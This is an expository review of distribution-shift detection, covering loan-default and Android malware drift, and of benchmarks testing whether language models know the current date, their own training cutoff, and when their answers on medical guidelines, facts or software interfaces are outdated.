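*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) presents a test that searches for rival classifiers in much the same way as Rejectron, the abstaining algorithm described earlier, but judges a whole batch of new data at once. The test repeats the search on batches of unused old data to measure how much disagreement is normal. It raises an alarm if the rivals disagree with the original classifier more often on the new batch than on, say, 95% of the old batches.

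The test therefore focuses on shifts that put the classifier's answers in doubt, and it can work with batches of a few dozen cases. It can still wrongly indicate that a shift is harmful, because the original classifier may be right on the unfamiliar inputs. Like Rejectron, it also misses cases where the inputs are familiar but the correct answers have changed.

Some systems check outcomes as well as inputs, to avoid reacting to harmless shifts. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tried this on 1.35 million loans with a classifier that predicts default. They trained it on loans from before 2010 and tested it on each year from 2010 to 2018. Their rule measures how far the borrowers' features have shifted from recent years. If the shift is small, the rule does nothing. If it is moderate, the rule adjusts the predicted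 probabilities, but only when outcomes show that they are badly calibrated. If it is large, the rule retrains the model.

With one retraining and two adjustments in nine years, the rule gave an average AUROC of 0.641, compared with 0.608 for a model that Rahman and Tabassum never updated and 0.661 for one that they retrained every year. This comparison favours the rule, because they chose its thresholds using data from all nine test years. The rule does nothing when the features are stable, even if the outcomes show that the model is failing, so it misses pure concept drift. It also retrains the model after any large change in the features, whether or not performance has fallen.

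### Confidence under shift

Several of these methods rely on a classifier becoming less confident where it becomes less accurate. In their 2019 paper *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia and colleagues tested how far this holds, partly by corrupting images with blur, noise and similar effects at increasing strengths. Confidence tended to fall as the corruption grew, but accuracy fell faster, so the models became overconfident.

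Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a network's confidence, made little difference under strong corruption. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on old data. This worked well on unaltered images, but the constant was wrong for corrupted ones. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best under corruption, though their calibration also worsened.

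Blurring images is a poor way to simulate the passage of time, because blur makes an input look unusual, while a new drug or hairstyle may not. The loan data provides more recent evidence with real dates. Rahman and Tabassum measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates across groups of loans with similar predicted probabilities. For the model that they never updated, the error averaged only 3.5 points over nine years. Its probabilities were roughly right on average, but with an AUROC of 0.608, they were little help in predicting which borrowers would default.

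Refitting the probabilities each year to the previous year's outcomes reduced the average error to 2.6 points, but reliability fluctuated more from year to year than without refitting. Rahman and Tabassum attribute this to overreaction to short-term noise.

### Malware, where attackers cause the drift

Malware detection is unusually demanding because malware developers alter their software to escape detection. *Trident* (2026) describes developers who submit early versions to public scanning services and modify the code until no scanner flags it. If the modified code matches harmless software in every feature that a classifier uses, this is concept drift in the strict sense, though security researchers often use the term for any temporal shift.

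For years, published Android malware detectors had near-perfect scores. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall R (the share of malicious apps that are flagged) as 2PR/(P + R). In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) used 129,000 Android apps to argue that scores of up to 0.99 were often products of the test design. An extended study by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), also titled *TESSERACT*, uses 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and sets three rules for a realistic test.

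- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- Within each test period, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise a classifier can learn to tell years apart, for example by which phone functions existed, instead of learning to recognise malware.
- The share of malware in the test must match its share in the world, which Kan and colleagues put at about 10% for Android.

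They applied these rules to Drebin, a well-known classifier that draws a flat boundary between harmless and malicious apps using features such as the permissions an app requests. In ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the years before splitting the apps into training and test sets, Drebin's F1 was 0.85. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on the following 48 months, F1 averaged 0.50. It was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. A neural network using the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.49.

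The third rule matters as much as the first. One version of Drebin, trained on apps that were 90% malware, had an F1 of 0.39 on later apps when 10% of them were malicious, and 0.80 when 90% were. Drift also varies by type of file. A detector of malicious PDFs averaged 0.97 over ten weeks, though ten weeks may be too short for much to change.

*Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) presents Transcendent, a system that tries to set aside the apps that a detector such as Drebin is likely to get wrong.

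1. It sets aside some training apps for calibration and scores how poorly each fits its class. With Drebin, an app fits poorly if it lies close to the boundary.
2. When a new app arrives and Drebin calls it harmless, say, Transcendent computes the share of harmless calibration apps that fit as poorly or worse. If 70 of 700 do, the new app's credibility is 0.10.
3. If the credibility is below a threshold for that class, Transcendent rejects the prediction and puts the app in quarantine for an analyst.

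Barbero and colleagues chose the thresholds to give the best F1 on the remaining apps while rejecting fewer than 15% of calibration apps. They tested three versions of Transcendent, which differ in how they set apps aside. Over the 48 later months, F1 averaged 0.44 to 0.48 on all apps and 0.76 to 0.95 on the apps that Transcendent kept. Thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities did much worse. F1 on the kept apps averaged 0.39 to 0.53, and in one of the three cases rejection lowered it slightly.

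For two of the three versions, F1 on the rejected apps was zero in every month. Barbero and colleagues infer that the classifier would have got all of these apps wrong, but an F1 of zero doesn't show this, because the score leaves out apps correctly classified as harmless. Rejections averaged about 26 apps a day, or some 38,600 over four years. The dataset contains only 26,387 malicious apps, so at least 12,000 of the rejected apps must have been harmless, and Drebin had probably classified most of those correctly. Quarantining 26 apps a day is still feasible, given an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day by hand.

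Kan and colleagues later tested one of the three versions with Drebin on almost the same apps. Their average F1 on the kept apps was 0.54, compared with 0.76 for Barbero and colleagues. Kan and colleagues used a shorter list of features, but they found that this barely affected Drebin's performance, so it probably doesn't explain such a large gap. They also compared rejection with labelling some of the new apps each month and retraining.

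| Strategy for Drebin | Apps labelled | Apps quarantined | Average F1 over 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reject doubtful predictions | 0 | 29,391 | 0.54 (kept apps only) |
| Label the most uncertain 1% | 1,993 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Label the most uncertain 25% | 50,355 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Label everything | 201,490 | 0 | 0.79 |

Labelling 1% of the apps, about 42 a month, gave nearly half the improvement of labelling them all. Drebin's uncertainty was evidently good enough to pick out useful apps for an analyst to label, even though it was a poor basis for rejecting predictions. Trident calls this selective labelling, known as active learning, the predominant way of countering drift in malware detection.

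Letting a model label new data itself is riskier than having an analyst do it. Barbero and colleagues also tested DroidEvolver, a detector that updates itself on new apps using its own predictions as labels. Its performance held steady for most of a two-year test, then deteriorated in the last four months as wrong labels made the model worse and led it to produce more wrong labels. Its drift check rejected more correct predictions than it kept.

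Transcendent's scoring rule also causes it to miss some errors. With Drebin, an app has low credibility only if it is close to the decision boundary. Malware that looks thoroughly harmless lies far from the boundary on the wrong side, so it gets high credibility and Transcendent keeps the incorrect classification.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) built *LAMDA*, a longer benchmark of just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four kinds of malware classifier on the apps from 2013 and 2014 and did not update them. The classifier that did best on those years, a set of decision trees built with the LightGBM software, had an F1 of 0.97 on them, 0.59 on 2016–2017 and 0.47 on 2018–2025. The share of malware it missed rose from under 2% in the first period to about 51% in the second and 64% in the third.

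Over the same periods, the share of harmless apps that it wrongly flagged fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. A security team that judged the classifier by complaints about false alarms would have seen an improvement, even though it was missing most new malware. Its scores again didn't decline steadily. They recovered in 2019–2022, then dropped sharply between 2023 and 2024.

Haque and colleagues also ran a label-free detector that measures how far each new app lies from the centre of its class in a neural network's internal representation, and flags the app as drifted if that distance is far outside the usual range. They report that drifted apps lie clearly further from the centre than the others, but this is true by definition, because the detector flags apps by their distance. This result doesn't show that the classifier gets the flagged apps wrong more often.

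The choice of data can also make detection look easy. An earlier evaluation of Transcend, the system on which Transcendent builds, simulated drift by joining two separate collections of apps. Barbero and colleagues found that, by one measure of the difference between distributions, the old and new malware in the joined collections differed more than three times as much as in their own data, where apps changed naturally over the years.

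Newer systems mostly extend these ideas. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) surveys methods that withhold low-confidence predictions, explain why a sample looks new, or adapt a detector using a few labelled samples. In one approach, Kalný and colleagues train decision trees on data from successive periods for six malware families and measure drift by comparing the trees.

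### From dated benchmarks to live use

Every case in a benchmark already has a label when an experiment starts, and researchers have often removed the cases where the right label was unclear. Haque and colleagues labelled an app malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and harmless if none did, and discarded those flagged by one to three. Kan and colleagues used the same rule and put the ambiguous share of their source archive at about 9%. A detector in actual use has to classify those apps too, and has to do so before the antivirus companies have decided how to label them.

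The share of malicious apps in the test data may also be unrealistic. About 37% of the apps in LAMDA are malicious. With that share and the LightGBM model's error rates for 2018–2025, 94% of its alarms would be genuine. If only 10% of apps were malicious, 75% of its alarms would be genuine, even with the same error rates.

Each benchmark also covers only one course of events, with few separate episodes of drift in nine yearly results for loans or four years of apps. A threshold that worked well may therefore have suited those episodes by luck. When Rahman and Tabassum resampled their nine years to estimate the uncertainty, the ranges for their different updating policies overlapped.

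Finally, tests on recorded data can't show how using a detector would change the data that comes later. The malware developers in these archives were evading the scanners of their day and had no chance to adapt to Transcendent. If an app store adopted it, they could test their apps against its quarantine rule, as they already do against public scanners. The loan dataset contains only loans that the lender granted, and a lender that starts refusing a group of borrowers because of a drift alarm will never learn whether they would have repaid.

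## Tests of whether language models know the date and their own cutoff

A language model needs both today's date and its own cutoff date to estimate how out of date its answers are. At the turnover rate assumed earlier, a model with a cutoff of September 2023 should estimate that about 35% of companies will have changed their chief executive by December 2026. If the model places its cutoff two years too early, its estimate will be about 50%. If it assumes that today is its cutoff date, its estimate will be zero.

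### The year implied by verb tense and the stated year

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) measured a model's "current year" in two ways. The first uses verb tense. A model will probably continue "In 1960 there" with "was", and "In 2040 there" with "will". For each year in a range such as 1950 to 2050, they compared the total probability of the past forms (was, were) with that of the present and future forms (is, are, will). The tense-implied year is the first year in which the present and future forms are more probable. The second measure, the stated year, is the average year a model gives in response to ten prompts such as "Today, the year is".

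They first applied the tense measure to 13 base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. The tense-implied year differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. That is a modest improvement on guessing 2023 every time, which would have given an average error of 1.15 years, because eight of the models had cutoffs in 2023 and the other five in 2020. But the measure did separate the two groups, giving 2019 or 2020 for every model with a 2020 cutoff and years from 2021 to 2024 for those with a 2023 cutoff.

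Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years. More than half of the remaining error came from one model, OLMo2-7B, whose tenses did not switch until January 2029. The other twelve models were off by less than five months on average.

Base models were much worse at stating the year. After pretraining, OLMo2-1B, a small model with public training data, gave years that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts. It gave a consistent year only after supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from example conversations. That year was 2023, which was both its cutoff year and the most common year in the fine-tuning examples.

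To find out why, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently gave 2021. When they instead added a constant to all such numbers, the year it gave shifted by the same amount, to within a year. Training the model to follow instructions therefore made its answer consistent, and the dates in the examples determined which year it gave.

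Neither measure shows models allowing for the time since training. A model that states 2023 in December 2026 is giving a stale answer, and chatbots that dispute the date with users may be making the same mistake. The tense-implied year also reflects old text. OLMo2's pretraining has two stages with different data, and the 1B model's tense-implied year moved from 2021 after the first stage to 2023 after the second. The year implied by simple counts of which tense followed "In [year] there" in the training text moved from 2020 to 2024, so a table of word counts would do about as well on this test as the model did.

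Facts were a less reliable guide to the cutoff than grammar. The Stanford group asked two OLMo2 models about the most recent instance of 18 recurring events, such as the Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time and a real but older answer 81% of the time, which shows that a model can be out of date even relative to its own training data. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the time and gave the answer that was current at their cutoff 25% of the time.

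### Causal tests

After fine-tuning, the two measures agree to within about a year, which might suggest that the model stores a single value for the current year and uses it for both. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by altering the hidden states of OLMo2-7B while it processed a prompt.

For the tense measure, the researchers used pairs of prompts with different years, such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there". They looked for a single weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state that controlled the tense. If such a sum exists, copying its value from the 2040 prompt into the 1960 prompt should change "was" to "will". They found one in layers 4 to 22, at the last token of the year (a token is a word or part of a word that the model processes as a unit). A randomly chosen sum gave the expected tense only 14% of the time, which was the share of pairs in which both years take the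 same tense. In the early layers, values copied from arithmetic problems such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is" also worked, so the sum there responds to any number that looks like a year.

They found no comparable mechanism for the stated year. Here they set the output of one part of the network to zero, over five consecutive layers and at one token, and measured how much the model's preference for its usual answer changed. In the tense prompts, doing this at the tokens of the year had large effects. In prompts asking for the date, the tokens and layers that mattered differed across the four wordings. The most influential token was often the first in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time.

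The positive result is stronger evidence than the negative one, because Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the stated year only by switching off parts of the model, and that method could miss a mechanism spread over many tokens. Both results concern only the current year and don't cover probes for individual changed facts.

### Attempts to change both years together

Developers often put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The Stanford group tested whether this or other methods could move both years to a chosen target.

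| Method, applied to versions of OLMo2-1B | Stated year | Tense-implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Give the target year in the system prompt | Correct for 94.6% of 351 targets | Correct for 1.7% of 351 targets |
| Fine-tune on examples with shifted years | Within 1 year for all 8 targets | Correct for 1 of 8, within 3 years for 3 |
| Edit the weights that give the stated year | Correct for all 8 targets | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
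| Edit the weights that link years to tenses | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within 6 years for all 8 targets |

The 94.6% figure is for a model fine-tuned with a year in its system prompt. A model without that training stated the right year for 50.7% of the target years. The year implied by each model's use of tense stayed between 2019 and 2030, although the target years ran from 1900 to 2250.

Newer and larger models also failed to reliably shift both the year they stated and the year their verb tenses implied. When the system prompt gave the target year, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, always stated the right year, but its tenses implied the right year for only 53.3% of targets, the best result of any model on the tense measure. The 9-billion-parameter version also stated every year correctly, but its tenses implied the right year only 1.1% of the time.

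Most of these targets are far outside the few years after the cutoff that a developer would need. Fine-tuning did better on that kind of shift. For the 2029 and 2041 targets, it moved both years to within a year of the target, but the model's tenses over the whole range fitted those targets much less well than after weight editing. For the 1988 target, the tense-implied year stayed at 2020. Van Adrichem and colleagues report the two weight edits separately, so their results don't rule out that applying both to one model would work.

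However, the prompting results show that a model can state the correct date while another part of its output still reflects its training data. A correct date in a reply is therefore weak evidence that the model's other answers take the date into account.

### Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

A model's cutoff is a roughly fixed date, so researchers can compare the cutoff the developer declares and the one the model gives with what the model can answer. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *LLMLagBench*, using questions about the news. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions. They then selected by hand 1,713 questions that they judged nobody could have answered accurately before the event. A typical question is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. A second model scored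 each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it agreed with a reference answer.

To find the cutoff, they put the scores in date order and ran a change-point algorithm called PELT, which divides the sequence into segments and represents each by its average. Extra segments can only improve the fit, so the algorithm adds a penalty for each cut and minimises the sum of the error and the penalties. Suppose 50 questions score 2 and the next 50 score 0. A single segment would have an average of 1 and a total squared error of 100. A cut in the middle would reduce the error to 0, so the algorithm would make it if the penalty were below 100.

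| Model | Declared cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Measured change points | Abstention by segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 6.5% before the first, 77% after the last |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 29%, 47%, 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 6%, 32% |

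Grok-4 scored about 1.7 on average until its declared cutoff, then its score fell sharply. The developer's date was therefore right, and the cutoff the model reported was about a year too early. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 and then to 0.05. GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 0.72 even on events before September 2023 and 0.19 on later ones, so its knowledge declined ten months before its declared cutoff. The model itself reported a cutoff two years before that decline.

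Models often reported cutoffs that were too early. Of the 34 models with a measured change point, at least ten reported a cutoff a year or more before their last change point, and none reported one a year or more after it. This is probably because pretraining text describes earlier models, since nobody can write about a model's cutoff before the model exists. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, gave September 2021, the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. A developer can teach a model the right date in post-training, but the model is then repeating a date it learned and may be unable to detect where its own knowledge becomes sparse.

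More recent models may do better. In August 2026, Shankar asked models for today's date and found that their answers correlated fairly well with cutoffs he had estimated from a quiz on dated events (*Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, 2026). He had to exclude recent OpenAI models because OpenAI's API adds the real date to every request, so any test that asks them for the date would measure only whether they can read it in the prompt.

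### Why one model can have several cutoffs

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two change points, such as Claude Sonnet 4, may have finished pretraining in early 2023 and later been trained on a smaller amount of newer text. This is plausible in general, but there is reason to doubt it here because thirteen of the models they tested, from nine developers, have a change point in February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have all stopped collecting most of their data in the same month. The questions may instead have become harder at that point, or the developers may have relied on the same sources.

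In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that one model has several cutoffs. They define a model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model fits best. To find it, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and computed each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff.

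The method found March 2020 for models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a Wikipedia copy from that month. But RedPajama fitted the 2019 versions of Wikipedia best, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes of this mismatch.

- Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a regularly repeated copy of a large part of the web. Each new crawl contains many old pages, including old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. One model fitted Wikipedia from around January 2020 even though its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site.
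- Developers try to remove duplicates but often miss copies that differ slightly. Many near-identical old versions of an article can then outweigh the single newest one.

The cutoff also depends on the subject. Meta declares a December 2023 cutoff for Llama-3.3-70B, but LLMLagBench found change points in February and September 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on monthly economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and found that its accuracy fell to about chance after mid-2021. A share price on a particular day probably appears in far fewer documents than a major news event, so a model needs more text about a period to learn the price.

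The definition of a cutoff matters too, because knowledge usually fades over several months. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve to a model's monthly accuracy on financial questions. The curve starts at a high level, falls in a straight line and then stays at a low level. The paper defines the cutoff as the first month at the low level. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the decline began in October 2025 and reached the low level in June 2026. Shankar uses the midpoint of the decline, which for the same curve would be about February 2026.

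### Measured cutoffs of newer models

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues also maintain a live leaderboard for LLMLagBench. In June 2026, its newest entries were GPT-5, from August 2025, and models from late 2025. The last change points for GPT-5 (October 2024) and Gemini 3 Pro (December 2024) were within about a month of their declared cutoffs. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.5. The leaderboard lists the model's declared cutoff as August 2025, but its average score fell from 1.40 for events in 2024 to 0.62 for February 2025 and 0.21 for March. The leaderboard had no self-reported cutoffs for these models. Its questions ended in October 2025, so it could not measure a cutoff in 2026.

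FinCutBench can, because its 9,000 multiple-choice questions run to September 2026.

| Model | Declared cutoff | First month at the low level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None | June 2026 |

If a model's knowledge ended on 30 April, its accuracy should fall to its low level in May, so the result for GPT-6 Astra is close to the declared date. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is further from its declared date, though Li and colleagues' estimates for it ranged from March to June when they resampled the questions. Shankar used a quiz to estimate that this model family's knowledge ended in late February. To check for changes in difficulty, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four much older models, whose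 accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

They also found different cutoffs for different subjects within one model. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in March 2026 on market movements, in June on industries, and in August on economic data and policy. The August date is later than the declared cutoff, perhaps because a model can guess some economic figures from earlier ones.

Shankar, by contrast, found that Claude Opus 5 answered no more of his questions about recent events than models with a January 2026 cutoff did, although Anthropic declares a May 2026 cutoff for it. It also lacked newer version numbers of software packages. A model that applied its declared cutoff to all subjects would therefore be too confident about early 2026.

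### Whether abstention shows recognition

In LLMLagBench, models declined to answer between 13% (Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model) and 99% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of questions about events after their last change point. The prompt instructs every model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer, and many of the questions include the date of the event. A model could decline because it finds no trace of the event in what it learned, or because the date is later than a cutoff it learned in post-training. A model could do the latter even if it could not tell what it knew, so a high rate does not by itself show that a model recognises where its knowledge ends. Asking the same questions with the dates removed or changed would help to distinguish the two explanations.

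LLMLagBench gives a refusal 0, so its scores don't distinguish a model that declines to give an answer it knows from one that doesn't know the answer. Qian and colleagues avoid this by making each model choose an answer. Their test has 2,226 dated facts about the American economy and financial markets. In one prompt, the model picks a value from three or four options. In a separate prompt, each value appears twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once with a statement that the model doesn't.

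GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the facts that were hard to guess, compared with about 27% by chance, but it marked only 38% of all the facts as known. It was right on 95% of those it marked as known and 61% of those it marked as unknown. After the third quarter of 2024, where its measured knowledge ended, it marked every fact as unknown, and its accuracy fell to 33%. A test covering only this later period would overstate GPT-5's self-knowledge, because the model also marked 46% of the earlier facts as unknown and was right on 75% of those.

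GPT-5 and GPT-4o can recognise, to some extent, which facts they know. Among facts from the same period, GPT-5 was 18 percentage points more accurate on those it marked as known than on the rest, and GPT-4o was 39 points more accurate. A rule based only on dates could not produce these differences. Llama-3.3-70B seems to rely more on a learned date. It kept marking facts as known until early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy had dropped to chance and closer to its declared cutoff.

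Dates in the prompt also strongly affect which facts models mark as already known. Qian and colleagues asked models to predict each value, then asked again, telling them to assume it was the end of the previous month and to answer as they would on that date. The share of facts that GPT-5 marked as already known fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed (76% and 75%). This shows that a model can mark a fact as unknown while still using it to answer. It doesn't prove that the model's usual labels are unreliable, because a model that follows the instruction should mark these facts as unknown.

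Most questions in these tests concern a fixed date, so they measure whether a model admits ignorance of new events rather than whether it doubts an old answer. Pęzik and colleagues mention one exception, which they treat as a grading problem. The boxer George Foreman died in March 2025, and a model with an earlier cutoff, asked when he died, might say that he is still alive, which was true at its cutoff but is now out of date.

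## Tests of whether language models flag outdated answers

Questions like the one about George Foreman can show whether a model flags an outdated answer. A full test would mix questions about facts that changed after the cutoff with questions about similar facts that didn't. The questions would not hint at a change, and the answer format would allow a caveat such as "as of early 2025". The test would then compare how often the model adds a caveat in each case. Existing benchmarks mostly measure how often a model gives an outdated answer, and several don't allow caveats.

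### Medical guidelines that changed

Medical guidelines suit this kind of test because professional societies date the revisions they publish. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a benchmark built from these guidelines.

1. They collected 23,195 papers that PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, labels as guidelines or that have "guideline" in the title.
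2. A language model picked out the real guidelines and linked each one to earlier guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic. This produced 3,411 sequences.
3. A language model compared newer guidelines with older ones and extracted recommendations that had changed in substance. A second model checked the results, leaving 721 changes.
4. A language model turned each change into a multiple-choice question about a patient. The options are the newer recommendation, the older one, two plausible but wrong alternatives (distractors) and "I don't know".

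One of the benchmark's questions describes a Korean woman with a large waist, high blood sugar, a fatty liver and a body mass index of 24.2. Under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline she was not obese, because the threshold was 25. Under its 2024 guideline, which also takes waist size into account, she is. The question asks for the diagnosis under the guideline "issued in 2024", and every other question also names a year. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can match a recommendation to a date, but not whether it would flag an outdated one unprompted.

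| Model | Newer option | Outdated option | Distractors | "I don't know" | Outdated share of recommendations chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.69% | 15.05% | 2.87% | 2.50% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.11% | 16.85% | 3.06% | 0.00% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 44.95% | 7.59% | 1.67% | 36.67% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.32% | 15.86% | 6.20% | 31.62% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.64% | 23.81% | 16.09% | 0.46% | 24% |

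The last column leaves out "I don't know" and invalid responses, which made up about 9% of the total for each of the three GPT models. GPT-5 chose the outdated option about ten times as often as the average distractor, so most of its errors were probably not random guesses. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier benchmark, MedChangeQA, in which eight models often gave medical verdicts that newer evidence had overturned.

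GPT-4o often answered "I don't know", but it doesn't seem to have done so mainly on questions where it would otherwise have chosen the older recommendation. If it had, that option should be rare among its remaining answers, but it made up 14% of them, compared with 17% for GPT-5. The pattern is clearer in the two Qwen models. The larger one declined 32% of the time and the smaller one almost never, yet outdated recommendations made up nearly the same share of the answers each gave. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the models also differ in what they know.

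Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the year of the newer guideline increased, with no sharp drop at each model's cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contains less text about newer guidelines, while older ones have had years to accumulate citations. That is plausible, but a sharp drop could easily go undetected in this benchmark. Its newer guidelines span 2008 to 2026, so an average year has only about 38 questions, and there are few years to compare after a recent cutoff. A model can also pick the newer option without having seen the guideline, since guidelines often formalise trial results published earlier, and in one of the benchmark's sample questions the correct option is also the longest and most detailed.

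### Older guidelines and search agents

Guan and colleagues tested recall of older guidelines by changing only the year in each question, so that the older recommendation became the right answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for the newer guidelines. They take this as a sign that training may cause models to forget historical knowledge.

Models may instead have learned both recommendations and choose the newer one regardless of the year. The year had some effect on GPT-5, which chose the older recommendation about 17% of the time when the question named the newer guideline and 38% when it named the older one. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 19% and 27%. Preferring the newer recommendation is fairly safe when a patient needs treatment today, but a model that doesn't link recommendations to dates has little basis for identifying one as old.

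A further experiment tested this link directly. For each year from 2000 to 2026, the models had to say whether they agreed with the older recommendation and whether they agreed with the newer one, according to the latest guideline that year. Their answers should switch in the year the new guideline appeared. GPT-5 produced the right pattern for 3.6% of the guideline pairs and an incoherent one for 78%. This is a strict standard, since each pattern consists of 54 answers, but GPT-5 also switched coherently in the wrong year for only 5% of pairs.

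Guan and colleagues then connected two models to ToolUniverse and Biomni, systems that let a model search the biomedical literature.

| Model | Search system | Accuracy, newer guidelines | Accuracy, older guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
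| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

(The figures without search are higher than in the main test, apparently because they leave out invalid and "I don't know" responses.)

The largest gain was 14 points, for GPT-5 on older guidelines, and two of the four results on newer guidelines got worse. In one case that Guan and colleagues examined, the agent found the right guideline but still answered incorrectly, which they attribute to conflicting information from other search results. Missing detail may also have contributed, because the question was about follow-up after treatment for a stomach tumour and the guideline abstract the agent retrieved doesn't mention follow-up.

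### Facts checked against Wikidata

An earlier benchmark, *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024), asked 24 models 130 questions about national leaders, athletes' teams and the heads of large organisations. The questions asked about the present without naming a year, which is closer to how people use chatbots. It checked the answers against Wikidata, a public database that records who held each position and when. An answer was correct if it matched the entry for December 2023, outdated if it matched an earlier one, and irrelevant otherwise.

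GPT-2, from 2019, was correct on 26% of the facts and outdated on 42%. The version of ChatGPT tested was correct on 57% and outdated on 35%, and GPT-4 was correct on 80% and outdated on 13%. These figures overstate the models' accuracy, because Mousavi and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and counted a fact as correct if any answer was right.

DyKnow shows how common outdated answers were, but not whether the chat models would have flagged them. The prompt for those models included the instruction "Answer with the name only", so a model that followed it could not add a caveat.

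### Outdated software interfaces

Software libraries provide another record of changes with known dates. A library is a collection of ready-made functions that other programs can call, and its interface specifies the functions' names and the arguments they accept. New versions add, remove and alter functions, so a call that was right for one version can be wrong for another.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of three Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It divided the functions into stable ones, which were identical in every version, and ones that changed. The models had to fill in a missing function call, name a function from its description, and recall a function's arguments for a given version.

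| Model | Stable functions | Changing functions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |

The scores are averages over the tasks, out of 100. The gap halved between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, so later models may have narrowed it further. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is the newest model in any of this section's benchmarks. None of them covers GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models.

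Telling a model which version the project used hardly helped. For PyTorch functions that change between versions, the effect on accuracy ranged from −0.1 to 1.6 points across the three models tested, or from 1.7 to 2.8 points when they could reason at length first. Describing what the function does added 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the models are largely "version-oblivious".

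This conclusion is slightly too strong for function names. Only about 1% of the names that models gave belonged to the wrong version, so there were few such errors that specifying the version could correct. Most wrong answers were real functions from the right version that did something else. The evidence is stronger for arguments. When models had to list all of a function's arguments for a given version, generally 6% to 14% of the arguments they listed belonged to a different version.

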